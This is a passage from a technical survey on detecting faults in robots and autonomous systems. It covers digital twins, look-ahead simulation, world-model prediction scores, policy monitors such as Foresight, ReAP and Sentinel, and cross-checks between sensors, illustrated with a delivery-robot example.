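Definitions of a digital twin vary. Chen and colleagues require data to flow both ways, so that the simulation also influences what the real system does. They call a simulation that receives data automatically but sends none back a digital shadow. According to a survey they cite, fewer than 10% of studies on digital twins demonstrate data flowing from the simulation back to the real system. By this standard, a simulation that only scores how far the robot deviates from expected behavior is a shadow, and it becomes part of a twin when its alarm can stop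 the robot.

Software can keep a simulation in step with the real system by resetting its state or adjusting its parameters. If it resets the simulated speed to 0.9, the simulated motor is still healthy, so the gap reopens at once. If it instead reduces the simulated motor's strength to 90%, the gap stays closed and the alarm stops. The evidence of the fault is then in the motor strength, so a robot that adjusts its simulation this way should record that value and raise an alarm when it falls too far.

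A twin that resets to the estimated state can also agree with a wrong estimate. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes simulated flights of a drone that navigates without satellite positioning. In 95% of cases the twin's prediction was within 1.34 centimetres of the position estimated from the sensors. According to the paper, this agreement doesn't imply that the estimated position was accurate.

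### Running ahead of real time

A look-ahead simulation starts from the current state and runs faster than real time to predict whether the current plan will reach the desired state. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a wider shift in drone testing from simulations run before a flight to simulations that receive live data.

For example, the delivery robot may be 57 metres from a crossing it must reach within 60 seconds, with its command fixed at 1.0. A look-ahead simulation with a healthy motor predicts that it will arrive in 57 seconds, but with its weak motor it will need 63. If the software has already reduced the simulated motor's strength to 90%, the simulation predicts 63 seconds, and the robot can detect almost a minute in advance that its plan will fail.

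The look-ahead compares a predicted state with the desired one, so it can give an alarm before anything has gone wrong. But any error in the model carries over into the prediction. The look-ahead can account for the weak motor only if the comparison with past measurements has detected it, and for a steep ramp on the route only if the ramp is on the map. To look 60 seconds ahead once a second, the simulation has to run at least 60 times as fast as real time.

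### A faulty system or a faulty simulation

A deviation can mean that the machine has failed or that the simulation is wrong. *Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems* (2024) lists possible causes of both kinds. In the real system, a part may have broken or something unexpected may have happened nearby. In the simulation, or digital twin, the equation solver may have a bug or the model may leave out too much. In the paper's example, someone has opened the lid of an incubator. No part is broken, and the simulation is correct for a closed lid, but the two no longer match. An ordinary controller keeps heating to reach the requested temperature. A system that compares the incubator with its twin detects the divergence within a few control cycles and turns off the heater.

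Mertens and Denil explain that engineers can compare a simulation with the machine it models either to validate a digital twin or to detect faults. When validating the twin, they trust the machine, so a mismatch means the simulation is wrong and needs recalibration. If they trust the simulation instead, they can use the same comparison to find faults in the machine that need repair.

Their experiment illustrates how interchangeable the two cases are. They wanted to imitate worn bearings on a model crane by tightening its screws, but found it hard to return the screws to exactly their original setting. So they left the crane alone and raised the top speed in the simulation, which also makes the crane slower than its simulation predicts.

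Recalibrating the simulation gives some further evidence about the cause of a mismatch. If a new parameter value restores the match, the machine may have worn or the old value may have been wrong. If no value does, the system has changed in a way that the model's equations can't describe, and engineers need a different model. However, the fit can be poor. Mertens and Denil estimated the crane's top speed from each deviating run. The estimates averaged 0.294 metres per second when the search started from the planned speed and 0.279 when it started 10% lower. The measured speed was 0.282.

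Other comparisons could help show whether the delivery robot or its simulation is at fault. If every robot in a fleet deviates from the simulation in the same way, the simulation is probably wrong, or the robots have all met the same weather. If only one deviates, it needs an inspection. The robot can also drive along a test strip and compare its speed with the speed it recorded there when it was new, which doesn't involve the simulation.

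Buchholz and colleagues' software learns the usual difference between the vehicle and its simulated twin, and raises an alarm only when the current difference departs from that baseline. It updates the baseline while an operator confirms that the vehicle is working normally. A constant error in the simulation therefore causes no alarm. As with any regular recalibration, however, the updates may also hide a slow decline in the vehicle.

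A single baseline also fails when the simulation's error depends on what the machine is doing. A 2% error in the robot's motor causes a gap of 0.02 metres per second at full speed but only 0.01 at half speed. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes*, deal with this by learning the error for each kind of motion. Their method has four steps:

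1. It compares an equation model of an underwater vehicle with the measured motion, and calculates the extra force that would explain any discrepancy.
2. During fault-free runs, it learns how large this force normally is at different speeds, and how uncertain that value is.
3. In later runs, it subtracts the learned force from the calculated one.
4. It tests whether the remainder fits a loss of power in one of the seven thrusters, and estimates how much power that thruster has lost.

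The method was tested on a real vehicle in a laboratory water tank. It assumes that at most one thruster is faulty and that outside disturbances are negligible, so a current in the open sea could be mistaken for a weak thruster.

### Scoring the match one observation at a time

Many models give probabilities instead of a single expected value, and one surprising observation then proves little. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, score how well such a model predicts a running system. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. After the step, the monitor compares these probabilities with the state that occurred. One of their scoring rules, the Brier score, is

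$$\ell(\hat{y}, x) = \sum_{x'} \big(\hat{y}(x') - \mathbb{1}[x' = x]\big)^2$$

where $\hat{y}(x')$ is the predicted probability of state $x'$, and the last term is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others. A lower score is better.

For example, a model might give the delivery robot a 90% chance of climbing a kerb at the first attempt and a 10% chance of stalling. A successful climb then scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ and a stall scores $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$. The scores average 0.18 if the model is right, but 0.50 if the robot actually stalls 30% of the time.

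The monitor reports the average score so far, with a margin of error on either side. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data, and a monitor that recalculates it at every step will sooner or later be wrong by chance. Henzinger and colleagues use a wider interval $[L_t, U_t]$ that contains the true average score $E_t$ at all times at once, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

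$$P\big(E_t \in [L_t, U_t] \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The average score alone doesn't show whether a model is good. In the kerb example, even a perfect model would score 0.42 on average if the robot stalls 30% of the time, because individual attempts are unpredictable. A second version of the monitor therefore compares the model with a reference model on the same observations. Once the interval for the difference in scores excludes zero, the monitor reports which model predicts better. If the reference model describes a robot with a weak motor, a better score for that model is evidence of the fault.

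A third version gives more weight to errors that matter for safety. For example, if a safety proof relies on the system never leaving a certain group of states, a transition out of that group invalidates the proof, while an unexpected transition within it may be harmless.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitors only on simulated systems. When they inverted the model's probabilities, so that unlikely steps became likely, the second version needed on average 29 to 78 observations to rank the reference above the inverted model. A milder error was harder to detect. In three of eight test systems, the monitor couldn't distinguish the slightly wrong model from the true one within 1,000 observations, which would take the delivery robot 100 seconds.

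The method assumes that the monitor can observe the state exactly, which is rarely true of a robot. It also averages over the whole history, so it may react slowly to a late fault. After an hour of good predictions, 10 seconds of bad ones are less than 0.3% of the predictions it averages. A CUSUM doesn't have this problem, because its sum stays near zero while the system is healthy.

### Tests on real machines

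Mertens and Denil tested their comparison on a small physical gantry crane, about 50 by 70 centimetres. They set the threshold for each score at its highest value in ten normal runs. The crane then made fifty more runs, ten at each of five settings that made the simulated top speed between 2% and 20% too high. The table gives the smallest deviation that two of the scores detected.

| Score | Cart position | Cart speed | Rope angle |
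|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | No reliable detection |

Another score, which combined all the normalised distances in a run, stayed around or below its threshold even for large deviations. Every score had worked in an earlier, fully simulated test where the fault was a wrong rope length. Mertens and Denil conclude that it is hard to predict from a simulation which scores will work on the real machine.

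They report neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection delay. A new normal run would exceed the highest of ten earlier scores with a probability of one in eleven, or about 9%, by the ranking argument behind conformal calibration. False alarms would be more frequent if any of several scores can raise the alarm. The comparison happens after each run, so the alarm cannot stop the run in which the deviation first appears.

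Many other published tests are only simulated. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) trains and tests a fault detector on 1,600 simulated flights that cover 20 classes of fault. The simulator also produces fault-free counterparts of faulty flights, so the two differ only in the fault, whereas a real aircraft always differs from its simulation in other ways too. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) reports that its algorithm located faults correctly in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the fault, but describes its tests of the complete algorithm as simulations. The algorithm starts diagnosing when a pressure deviates by more than 0.02 bar and stops only when the deviation is back within 0.01 bar, which should keep noise from switching the diagnosis on and off.

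Real flights with deliberate faults could provide better test data. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) describes flights in calm wind in which an aircraft first flew normally and then with a fault introduced in one rotor. The researchers used the recordings to train a classifier, not to check a simulation. Similar recordings could also be used to count a twin's false alarms during normal flight and to measure how long it takes to detect a fault after the known start time.

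### Computing time and delays

The delivery robot's equation takes a few arithmetic operations per step, but a simulation of water or of wheels on rough ground can take far more, and repeated runs with different settings multiply that number. Mertens and Denil had no trouble simulating one crane, but they expect that many machines could overload the system. Chen and colleagues add that a twin's simulation shares computing resources with state estimation and decision-making. In the simulated drone flights without satellite positioning, some control cycles exceeded their time limit.

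A system can save computing time by using a simple check to determine when a more demanding one is needed. *TiLA* (2020) describes a factory in which software first monitors for a symptom, such as parts taking longer than usual to inspect, and then compares the machine with its digital twin to confirm the fault. This method misses any fault that doesn't cause the symptom.

The robot could also send its data to a more powerful computer in the warehouse. *Challenges in Digital Twin Development for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2021) warns that the delay between the twin and the machine must then have a known upper limit. The connection can also fail. *A Case Study on the Application of Digital Twins* (2025) tests a rover whose twin sends it a regular "heartbeat" signal. When the researchers made the twin unavailable, a monitor on the rover detected the loss and the rover switched to its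 own basic cruise control.

Two programs can produce different behaviour from the same equations. Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that when engineers connect several simulators, the result depends on the order in which they run and on the size of their time steps. The real machine also has its own delays and update rates. A deviation can therefore come from the timing of the software, even if every equation is right and every part is working.

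### Surroundings that the simulation leaves out

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) lists terrain, contact, sensing and timing among the things robot simulators get wrong. It also warns that simulations with similar overall results can contain different errors. For instance, two simulations might both predict that a robot will arrive, but give different distances between the robot and a wall along the way.

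Mertens and Denil regard their crane model as valid indoors but not in a harbour. If a gust moved the container, the comparison could show that something was wrong but not that wind was the cause. The delivery robot has the same problem on gravel or in deep snow. A map or a weather report can supply some of the missing conditions, but neither can show that a pedestrian is leaning on the robot.

A simulation can also leave out part of the machine itself. In the drone tests, two simulations calculated the energy used over the same 445 seconds as 58.5 and 9.75 watt-hours. The simulated battery monitor reported that no charge was left, while the twin's battery input stayed fixed at 100%. The close match in position did not reveal this, because the position comparison did not depend on the battery.

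Writing equations for every such effect soon becomes impractical, so some twins learn from recordings instead. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) uses a learned model of a ship to predict the ship's next state from its current state and its rudder and propeller settings.

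## Learned world models as the source of expectations

A ship's position, heading and speed are just a few numbers, and a model can learn from recordings how they change. The view of a cluttered table is much harder to predict. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. Each of its cameras produces about 60 images a second, and each image is 1,280 by 720 pixels, or almost 2.8 million numbers. Nobody can write an equation for how those numbers change when a gripper pushes a cable aside, because they depend on the lighting and on the shape and position of everything in view.

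The controller of such a robot is often also a neural network, called a policy, that turns camera images into movement commands. It learns to do this by trial and error or by imitating people. Many policies output only commands and do not predict what the next image should look like, so a monitor has nothing to compare that image with. A world model, which learns to predict future observations from past observations and actions, can supply this prediction.

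### From one camera image to the next

A monitor with a world model repeats four steps:

1. An encoder, a neural network that researchers usually train in advance on many images or videos, compresses the current image into a shorter list of numbers $z_t$, known as a latent. In Huang and colleagues' surgical robot, each latent has 2,048 numbers.
2. The world model takes the recent latents and the commands $A_t$ that the policy is about to send, and predicts the latent $K$ images later, $\hat{z}_{t+K}$.
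3. The robot carries out the commands, and the encoder compresses the new image into $z_{t+K}$.
4. The monitor scores how badly the new latent fits the prediction.

The simplest score is the squared distance between the two latents:

$$r_{t+K} = \lVert z_{t+K} - \hat{z}_{t+K} \rVert^2$$

The difference between the predicted and observed latents is the residual of an equation model, except that both the state and the equation are learned in training. Comparing latents instead of pixels helps because a failure such as a dropped needle may change only a few pixels, while a harmless moving shadow can change thousands.

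The commands matter because the same image can show normal operation or a failure, depending on what the robot has just done. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object lying on a table. This is expected before a grasp or after the robot puts the object down, but after a command to lift, it means the grasp missed.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, warn that a world model can predict plausible futures without correctly predicting the effects of the robot's own actions. To measure the difference, Huang and colleagues removed the commands from their model, and the share of failures it detected through the wrist camera fell from 95.6% to 83.4%. The drop was larger in runs where the researchers altered how the robot carried out its commands, from 20 out of 20 detected to 11.

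Using prediction errors as a warning is older than today's world models. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, trace it to 2006, when Silva and colleagues used these errors to recognise that a learning program's environment had changed. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on images from a video game so that a policy could practise inside it. Researchers usually discarded such models after training. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) considered using world models to detect unusual events on the road, and *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) showed that predicted images differed radically from the real ones after a sudden change in the environment.

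### What the different scores measure

Suppose a robot arm pushes a ball towards a post. Normally the ball rolls past on the left or the right, equally often, and stops 4 centimetres to that side, give or take half a centimetre. Sometimes it jams against the post, which is a failure. A world model that gives one prediction may predict the average of the two normal outcomes, which is 0 centimetres, the position of the post.

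| Where the ball stops | Prediction error (cm) | Uncertainty of the prediction (cm) | Likelihood under normal motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm to the left | 4 | 4 | High |
| 4 cm to the right | 4 | 4 | High |
| Against the post | 0 | 4 | Almost zero |

Prediction error gives the wrong answer here because it is high for both normal outcomes and low for the failure. Model uncertainty, the spread of the model's predictions, is the same in every row because the model calculates it before the ball moves. It can still be useful, since predictions tend to spread out in unfamiliar situations and it may rise before anything has gone wrong. Likelihood measures how probable the actual outcome is, given the full range of normal outcomes, so it is the only score that singles out the jammed ball.

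The fourth kind of score, predicted risk, estimates whether a proposed action will lead to failure. The robot can calculate it before the push and choose a different action. But a model can learn to estimate risk only if its training data include failures, whereas the other scores need only examples of normal operation.

Likelihood is hard to calculate for a latent with thousands of numbers. Huang and colleagues use a technique called flow matching. During training, a network learns to move points of random noise along smooth paths until they become realistic latents for the next images, given the recent images and the commands. To score a real image, the monitor starts at its latent and follows the path backwards to a point $\hat{x}_0$. The score is

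$$r = \left\lVert \frac{\hat{x}_0}{\sigma} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model were perfect, each of the 2,048 squared terms would average 1 in normal operation, so the score would average 2,048. An abnormal outcome should lead back to a point farther out. The score is not the exact likelihood because it ignores how much the paths spread out or converge on the way.

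### Prediction errors in simulated robots and a quadcopter

Domberg and Schildbach tested plain prediction error with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy and a world model together. At each step the model predicts the next 16 observations. Once those steps have passed, the monitor averages the absolute differences:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|$$

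In one simulation, a walking figure fell to its knees after the researchers increased gravity by 50%, and the error rose with each fall. In another, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball at its target. The average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had already peaked at around 1.5 earlier in the run, while the healthy arm was picking up the ball. A single threshold high enough to ignore the pick-up would have missed the faulty elbow.

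The discrepancy was clearest in the elbow's speed. For such local faults, Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual variables or small groups. A change that affects the whole system, like stronger gravity, often causes small errors in many variables.

They also flew a real 600-gram quadcopter around a one-metre square and hit it with a broomstick. The error peaked clearly and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter regained its balance. It fluctuated more throughout the real flight than in simulation because the simulator was imperfect. These demonstrations show that the signal exists but not how reliable it is, because they include no detection rates, false-alarm rates or competing methods.

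### Opposite results for uncertainty

Huang and colleagues compared three scores from one world model. Their robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post in simulation. On a real da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot, it pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt. The tests covered 20 kinds of failure. Of the failed runs, 90 were the policy's own mistakes and the researchers provoked the other 230, for instance by opening the gripper or covering the camera image with simulated blood. All the methods in this table used the wrist camera:

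| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching score | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Prediction error, same world model | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Uncertainty, same world model | 4.1% | 0% |
| Likelihood of single images, without a world model | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| A vision-language model watching the video | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The gap remained when the researchers set each threshold afterwards to allow 5% false alarms per task, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain it. Prediction error still detected only 29.1% of the failures and uncertainty only 6.9%. The researchers give the same reasons the ball example suggests: prediction error can penalise normal variation, and uncertainty doesn't take the actual outcome into account.

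The camera's position mattered almost as much as the score. With a fixed camera viewing the whole workspace, the flow-matching score detected only 46.2% of the failures, probably because most of the evidence is near the instrument's tip.

Ward and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about uncertainty. They trained a small world model on 83 recordings of the cable robot working normally. In the test recordings, uncertainty detected 95.1% of failures, mostly dropped cables, and correctly passed 87.9% of normal runs. Prediction error detected 87.5% of failures and passed 88.3% of normal runs. They suggest that an abnormal outcome can match a single prediction by chance, and that a wide spread of predictions is a more reliable sign of failure.

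The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different uncertainty scores. Ward and colleagues' model learns to output a standard deviation with each prediction, while Huang and colleagues measured the spread of 16 samples from a different kind of model. The cable test was also small, with nine failed and seven normal recordings. Because a person was steering the robot over a remote link, the test shows that the score can recognise unusual motion on a real machine, but not that it can catch a policy's mistakes. Overall accuracy was 92.0% for uncertainty and 89.3% for a likelihood method without a world model. Each figure varied by more than six percentage points depending on which normal recordings the researchers used to set the threshold, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

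### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

At each step, Zhang and colleagues' monitor, Foresight, uses a world model to predict the result of the policy's next few commands. A second network takes the whole series of predictions so far and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1, without comparing the predictions with what happens next. This network learns from complete runs that people have marked as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. But training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the early steps when nothing was wrong yet.

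The researchers tested it on long simulated household and tabletop tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that a monitor detects and the share of successful runs that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Average length of a successful run | Foresight | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 253 steps | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1,484 steps | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 8,557 steps | 0.78 | 0.64 |

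The researchers reported each method at the false-alarm setting that gave it the best balanced accuracy in their tests, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They also measured how often a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Foresight's lead on the longest tasks is smaller by this measure, at 0.76 against 0.72, and a competitor is slightly ahead on the shortest tasks, at 0.91 against 0.89. On real robot arms, Foresight scored highest for three of four combinations of arm and policy. A simpler version that judged each moment separately scored only 0.50 to 0.59 on the real arms, so the order of events matters.

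*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two risk scores. A detector scores the current camera image, and a predictor estimates how the detector's latent will change if the robot carries out the proposed commands. The detector's final layer, which produces the first score, also converts the predicted latent into the second. The monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. Like Foresight, ReAP learns from successful and failed runs. In a failed run, the training label rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

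Liu and colleagues' main measure rewards early alarms. If an alarm comes at time $t_i$ in a failed run of length $T_i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{detected}}\Big(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\Big) + \frac{N_{\text{no alarm}}}{N_{\text{success}}}\right)$$

where $N_{\text{no alarm}}$ counts the successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always raises an alarm immediately. In four simulated tests with different policies, ReAP scored between 0.65 and 0.78, which was 3% to 13% better than the best competitor in each test.

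Balanced accuracy alone can hide a trade-off between accuracy and early detection. On one set of tasks, a competing method had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP, 0.81 against 0.77, but its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for ReAP. On a different test, another method raised alarms after only 16% of the run, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

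Looking ahead helped only slightly. On the tasks used for the detailed analysis, the detector alone scored 0.671, the predictor alone 0.683 and the two together 0.701. The predictor does depend on the commands. Its score fell to 0.618 when the researchers gave it commands from a different run of the same task, and to 0.520 when they retrained it with all commands set to zero. Training it only to predict future latents, without any failure labels for those predictions, gave 0.493, so an accurate forecast of the scene is not enough to predict failure.

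On a real robot, ReAP had the best time-weighted score for stacking plates and picking up cubes, but came second for folding cloth. Its predictor added about 14 milliseconds to each policy decision.

### Checking plans and progress with Sentinel

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which monitors a robot policy without a world model. One part compares the policy's successive plans with each other, and the other checks whether the task is progressing.

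Many policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. For example, a policy might plan steps 1 to 16, carry out the first eight and then plan steps 9 to 24, so both plans cover steps 9 to 16. If the first plan passes an obstacle on the left and the second passes it on the right, the policy is behaving erratically and may hit the obstacle.

Comparing one plan with the next directly would cause false alarms, because these policies choose partly at random and both routes may be fine. Sentinel therefore draws many possible plans at each point and measures the distance $D$ between the two distributions for the steps that overlap. It adds up these distances over the run:

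$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar{\pi}_i, \tilde{\pi}_{i+1})$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the distribution of the overlapping steps under plan $i$, and $\tilde{\pi}_{i+1}$ is their distribution under the next plan. Unlike a CUSUM, this sum never shrinks, so a successful run that takes unusually long could also trigger an alarm.

This check misses failures in which each of the policy's plans agrees with the one before. For example, the policy may stall, drift away from the task or put an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, the other half of Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video. The model receives a recording of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is failing.

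In simulated tests where most failures were of this calm kind, the consistency check detected only 44%. Adding the video check increased detection to 93% but raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the consistency check detected eight of ten failures and the video check detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

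Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the consistency check alone had a balanced accuracy between 0.51 and 0.58, close to guessing. The vision-language model that did poorly in Huang and colleagues' tests was Qwen3-VL-8B, used in a check based on Sentinel's video check, whereas Agia used GPT-4o for the chair task. How well the video check works evidently depends on the model, the task and the camera.

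### Hardware, failure data and warning times

| Monitor | Tested on real hardware? | Needs failures for training? | How early it warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, Domberg and Schildbach | Yes, a quadcopter | No | The error peaked around the blow; each full score takes 16 steps |
| Flow-matching score, Huang and colleagues | Yes, in two of four tasks | No | On average 0.98 seconds after the failure began |
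| Uncertainty, Ward and colleagues | Yes, recordings of a robot steered by a person | No | The score rose before a cable dropped, by an unstated time |
| Foresight, Zhang and colleagues | Yes, two robot arms | Yes | The main results rate whole runs, not warning times |
| ReAP, Liu and colleagues | Yes, three tasks | Yes | On average 31% to 59% of the way through failed runs in simulation |
| Sentinel, Agia | Yes, pushing a chair | No | On average 9.6 seconds into failed runs with the real robot |

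These times are not comparable, because only Huang and colleagues measured from the moment the failure began. Their average covers only the failures that the monitor detected, and detection times varied widely. The monitor took 0.07 seconds to detect simulated blood on the camera, but 3.44 seconds to detect a needle that started in an unusual position. In ReAP's tests, an alarm 40% of the way through a run might come well before or well after the robot makes a mistake. ReAP's figures also count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

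### Training on the same data as the policy

A world model often learns from the same recordings as the policy it monitors. Domberg and Schildbach regard this as an advantage. If the world model predicts badly, the recordings probably did not include the situation, so the policy's commands are unreliable too.

However, a world model may predict a situation well even though the policy handles it badly, and the monitor then raises no alarm. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their world model and policy learned from the same demonstrations, and the monitor detected 98.7% of the failures the researchers provoked but only 87.8% of the policy's own. But the policy's own failures may simply have been harder to see, since many involved insecure grasps and slight misalignments.

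One remedy is to add a second score. Huang and colleagues combined their score with one based on the likelihood of single images, and raised an alarm if either was too high. With the fixed camera, detection rose from 46.2% to 64.1% with no false alarms. With the wrist camera, it rose only from 95.6% to 97.2%, while false alarms rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. But the second score was trained on the same demonstrations, so it adds a different method but no independent data.

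Foresight's encoder learned from a huge collection of internet videos, so it depends less on the policy's data, but the part that predicts the effects of commands still has to learn from robot runs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a monitor trained with one policy works for another. A monitor trained on runs of a policy called π0.5 ranked failed runs of a simpler policy above successful ones 94% of the time. A monitor trained on the simpler policy and tested on π0.5 did so 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

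Zhang and colleagues suspect that recoveries explain the difference. When π0.5 is told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it may miss the lion, pick up the banana and go back for the lion. The simpler policy may fail after missing the lion, so a monitor with data from only that policy can misclassify a recovery as a failure.

### Unfamiliar but harmless scenes

A new tablecloth can make every image unusual without affecting the robot's work. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change, such as a different background colour, might trigger their alarm. In their tests on a simulated game in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into a slot, uncertainty generally rose when the block was orange or green instead of blue. But they had changed the colours to make the policy fail, so the test doesn't show how often the alarm would go off for a new colour that the policy can handle.

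Their monitor also reacted to rare events that were not failures. In one recording, its uncertainty rose during three attempts to grab a cable, all of which the operator abandoned. Such abandoned attempts made up only a small part of the training data. Ward and colleagues expect that more data would reduce the problem.

Agia tested harmless novelty by having two simulated robots close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The robots still succeeded in 41% of the runs. Three detectors that measured how much the scene differed from earlier successful runs raised false alarms in all of these successful runs. Sentinel's consistency check raised one in only 7% of them, because it measures whether the policy's plans agree rather than whether the box looks familiar.

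A world model that takes the commands into account falls between these two. It tests whether the scene changes as predicted, but an unfamiliar scene can also make its predictions worse and undermine the false-alarm guarantee of conformal calibration.

### Confident failures that look normal

If a robot smoothly places a cup on the wrong shelf, every movement has its expected effect. A world model that has seen many cups on shelves can predict each image correctly, and the policy's plans stay consistent throughout. Comparing the actual state with the predicted one therefore misses the error, as it does when the delivery robot's planning software commands the wrong speed.

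A failure can also start to look normal after it has happened. The world model bases each prediction on the most recent images, so once a needle lies in the wrong place, the model correctly predicts that it will stay there. Huang and colleagues note that an already abnormal history may weaken their score. In their tests, the wrist camera detected 82% of errors in object position, compared with at least 96% for each of the other three categories.

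Monitors that learn from failed runs can avoid this problem. If the training runs include cups on the wrong shelf, ReAP or Foresight can learn that this scene means failure, even though the motion is normal. Neither has such a basis for recognising a kind of mistake missing from its training data.

Sentinel's video check compares the scene with a description of the task, so it needs no examples of failure. But the check is slow, because GPT-4o takes 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia argues that this delay is acceptable because a robot that makes no progress rarely needs to be stopped immediately. That is reasonable for a robot that has stalled beside a chair, but a surgical robot that confidently inserts a shunt in the wrong place could do serious harm in 14 seconds.

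## Checking the system's picture of its surroundings

The delivery robot can compare its speed with a target, its last step with the result of an equation, and its camera image with a learned prediction. All these comparisons rely on the robot's estimates of how fast it is moving, where it is and what is around it. If those estimates are wrong, every comparison can pass while the robot does something dangerous.

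### A wrong speed that passes every check

Suppose the robot's speed sensor reads 10% low. The speed controller raises the command to 1.11 to hold the reading at 1.0 metre per second, and the residual is −0.022, the same as for the weak motor. A misdiagnosis can hide the fault completely. If the software diagnoses a weak motor and reduces the motor strength in its model to 90%, the model predicts a reading of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 1.11, which is 1.0. The residual is zero and the reading equals the desired speed, so the robot drives 11% too fast without triggering an alarm.

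The error also affects other checks. At 1.0 metre per second, the robot needs 1.1 metres to drive for one more cycle and then brake. At its actual speed of 1.11 metres per second, it needs 1.35 metres, even with good brakes, but its braking check still uses the reading of 1.0. If an obstacle is 1.2 metres away, the check passes and the robot drives another 11 centimetres before braking. It then hits the obstacle at 0.38 metres per second.

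A second speed measurement can separate the two faults. The robot might have a camera that points at the floor and measures how fast the floor moves past:

| Situation | Command | Wheel sensor (m/s) | Residual (m/s) | Floor camera (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor at 90% | 1.11 | 1.00 | −0.022 | 1.00 |
| Wheel sensor reads 10% low | 1.11 | 1.00 | −0.022 | 1.11 |
| Tyres 11% larger than the software assumes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.11 |

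In the last row, the tyres don't match the size used to calculate the speed. The motor turns the wheels exactly as fast as the model predicts, so there is no residual. A second wheel sensor wouldn't help, because its speed would be calculated from the same wrong size.

If two measurements differ, at least one is wrong, but a third source is needed to show which. The model can serve as that source because it gives the speed at which a healthy robot would settle for the current command. With the faulty wheel sensor, the camera and the model both give 1.11, so the wheel sensor is at fault. With the weak motor, both sensors give 1.00 and only the model gives 1.11, so the motor is at fault. Agreement between two of the three sources is good evidence only if those two can't easily share an error. With the wrong tyres, the wheel sensor and the model do share one, and both give 1.00 even though the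 camera's different reading is correct.

The second sensor doesn't have to be very precise. If the camera's typical error is 0.05 metres per second and the wheel sensor's is 0.02, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.054. The gap of 0.11 is only about two standard deviations in a single check, but more than six after the robot averages ten checks, which takes one second.

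### Checks between sensors, between modules and over time

Robots and cars also have to estimate what is around them. Their perception system, the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects, usually has several modules. One might detect objects in camera images, another in LIDAR data, and a third might combine the two lists.

Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, survey ways of combining such results. The simplest is to report an object if any detector finds it, or only if all of them do. Another is to require a minimum number of votes. Suppose that each detector misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 5% of empty scenes, and that the detectors' errors are independent:

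| Rule for reporting a pedestrian | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two detectors | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Both of two detectors | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three detectors | 0.7% | 0.7% |

These figures are optimistic, because fog affects several sensors at once and detectors trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. A radio broadcast of a traffic light's colour gives better independent evidence than a second camera.

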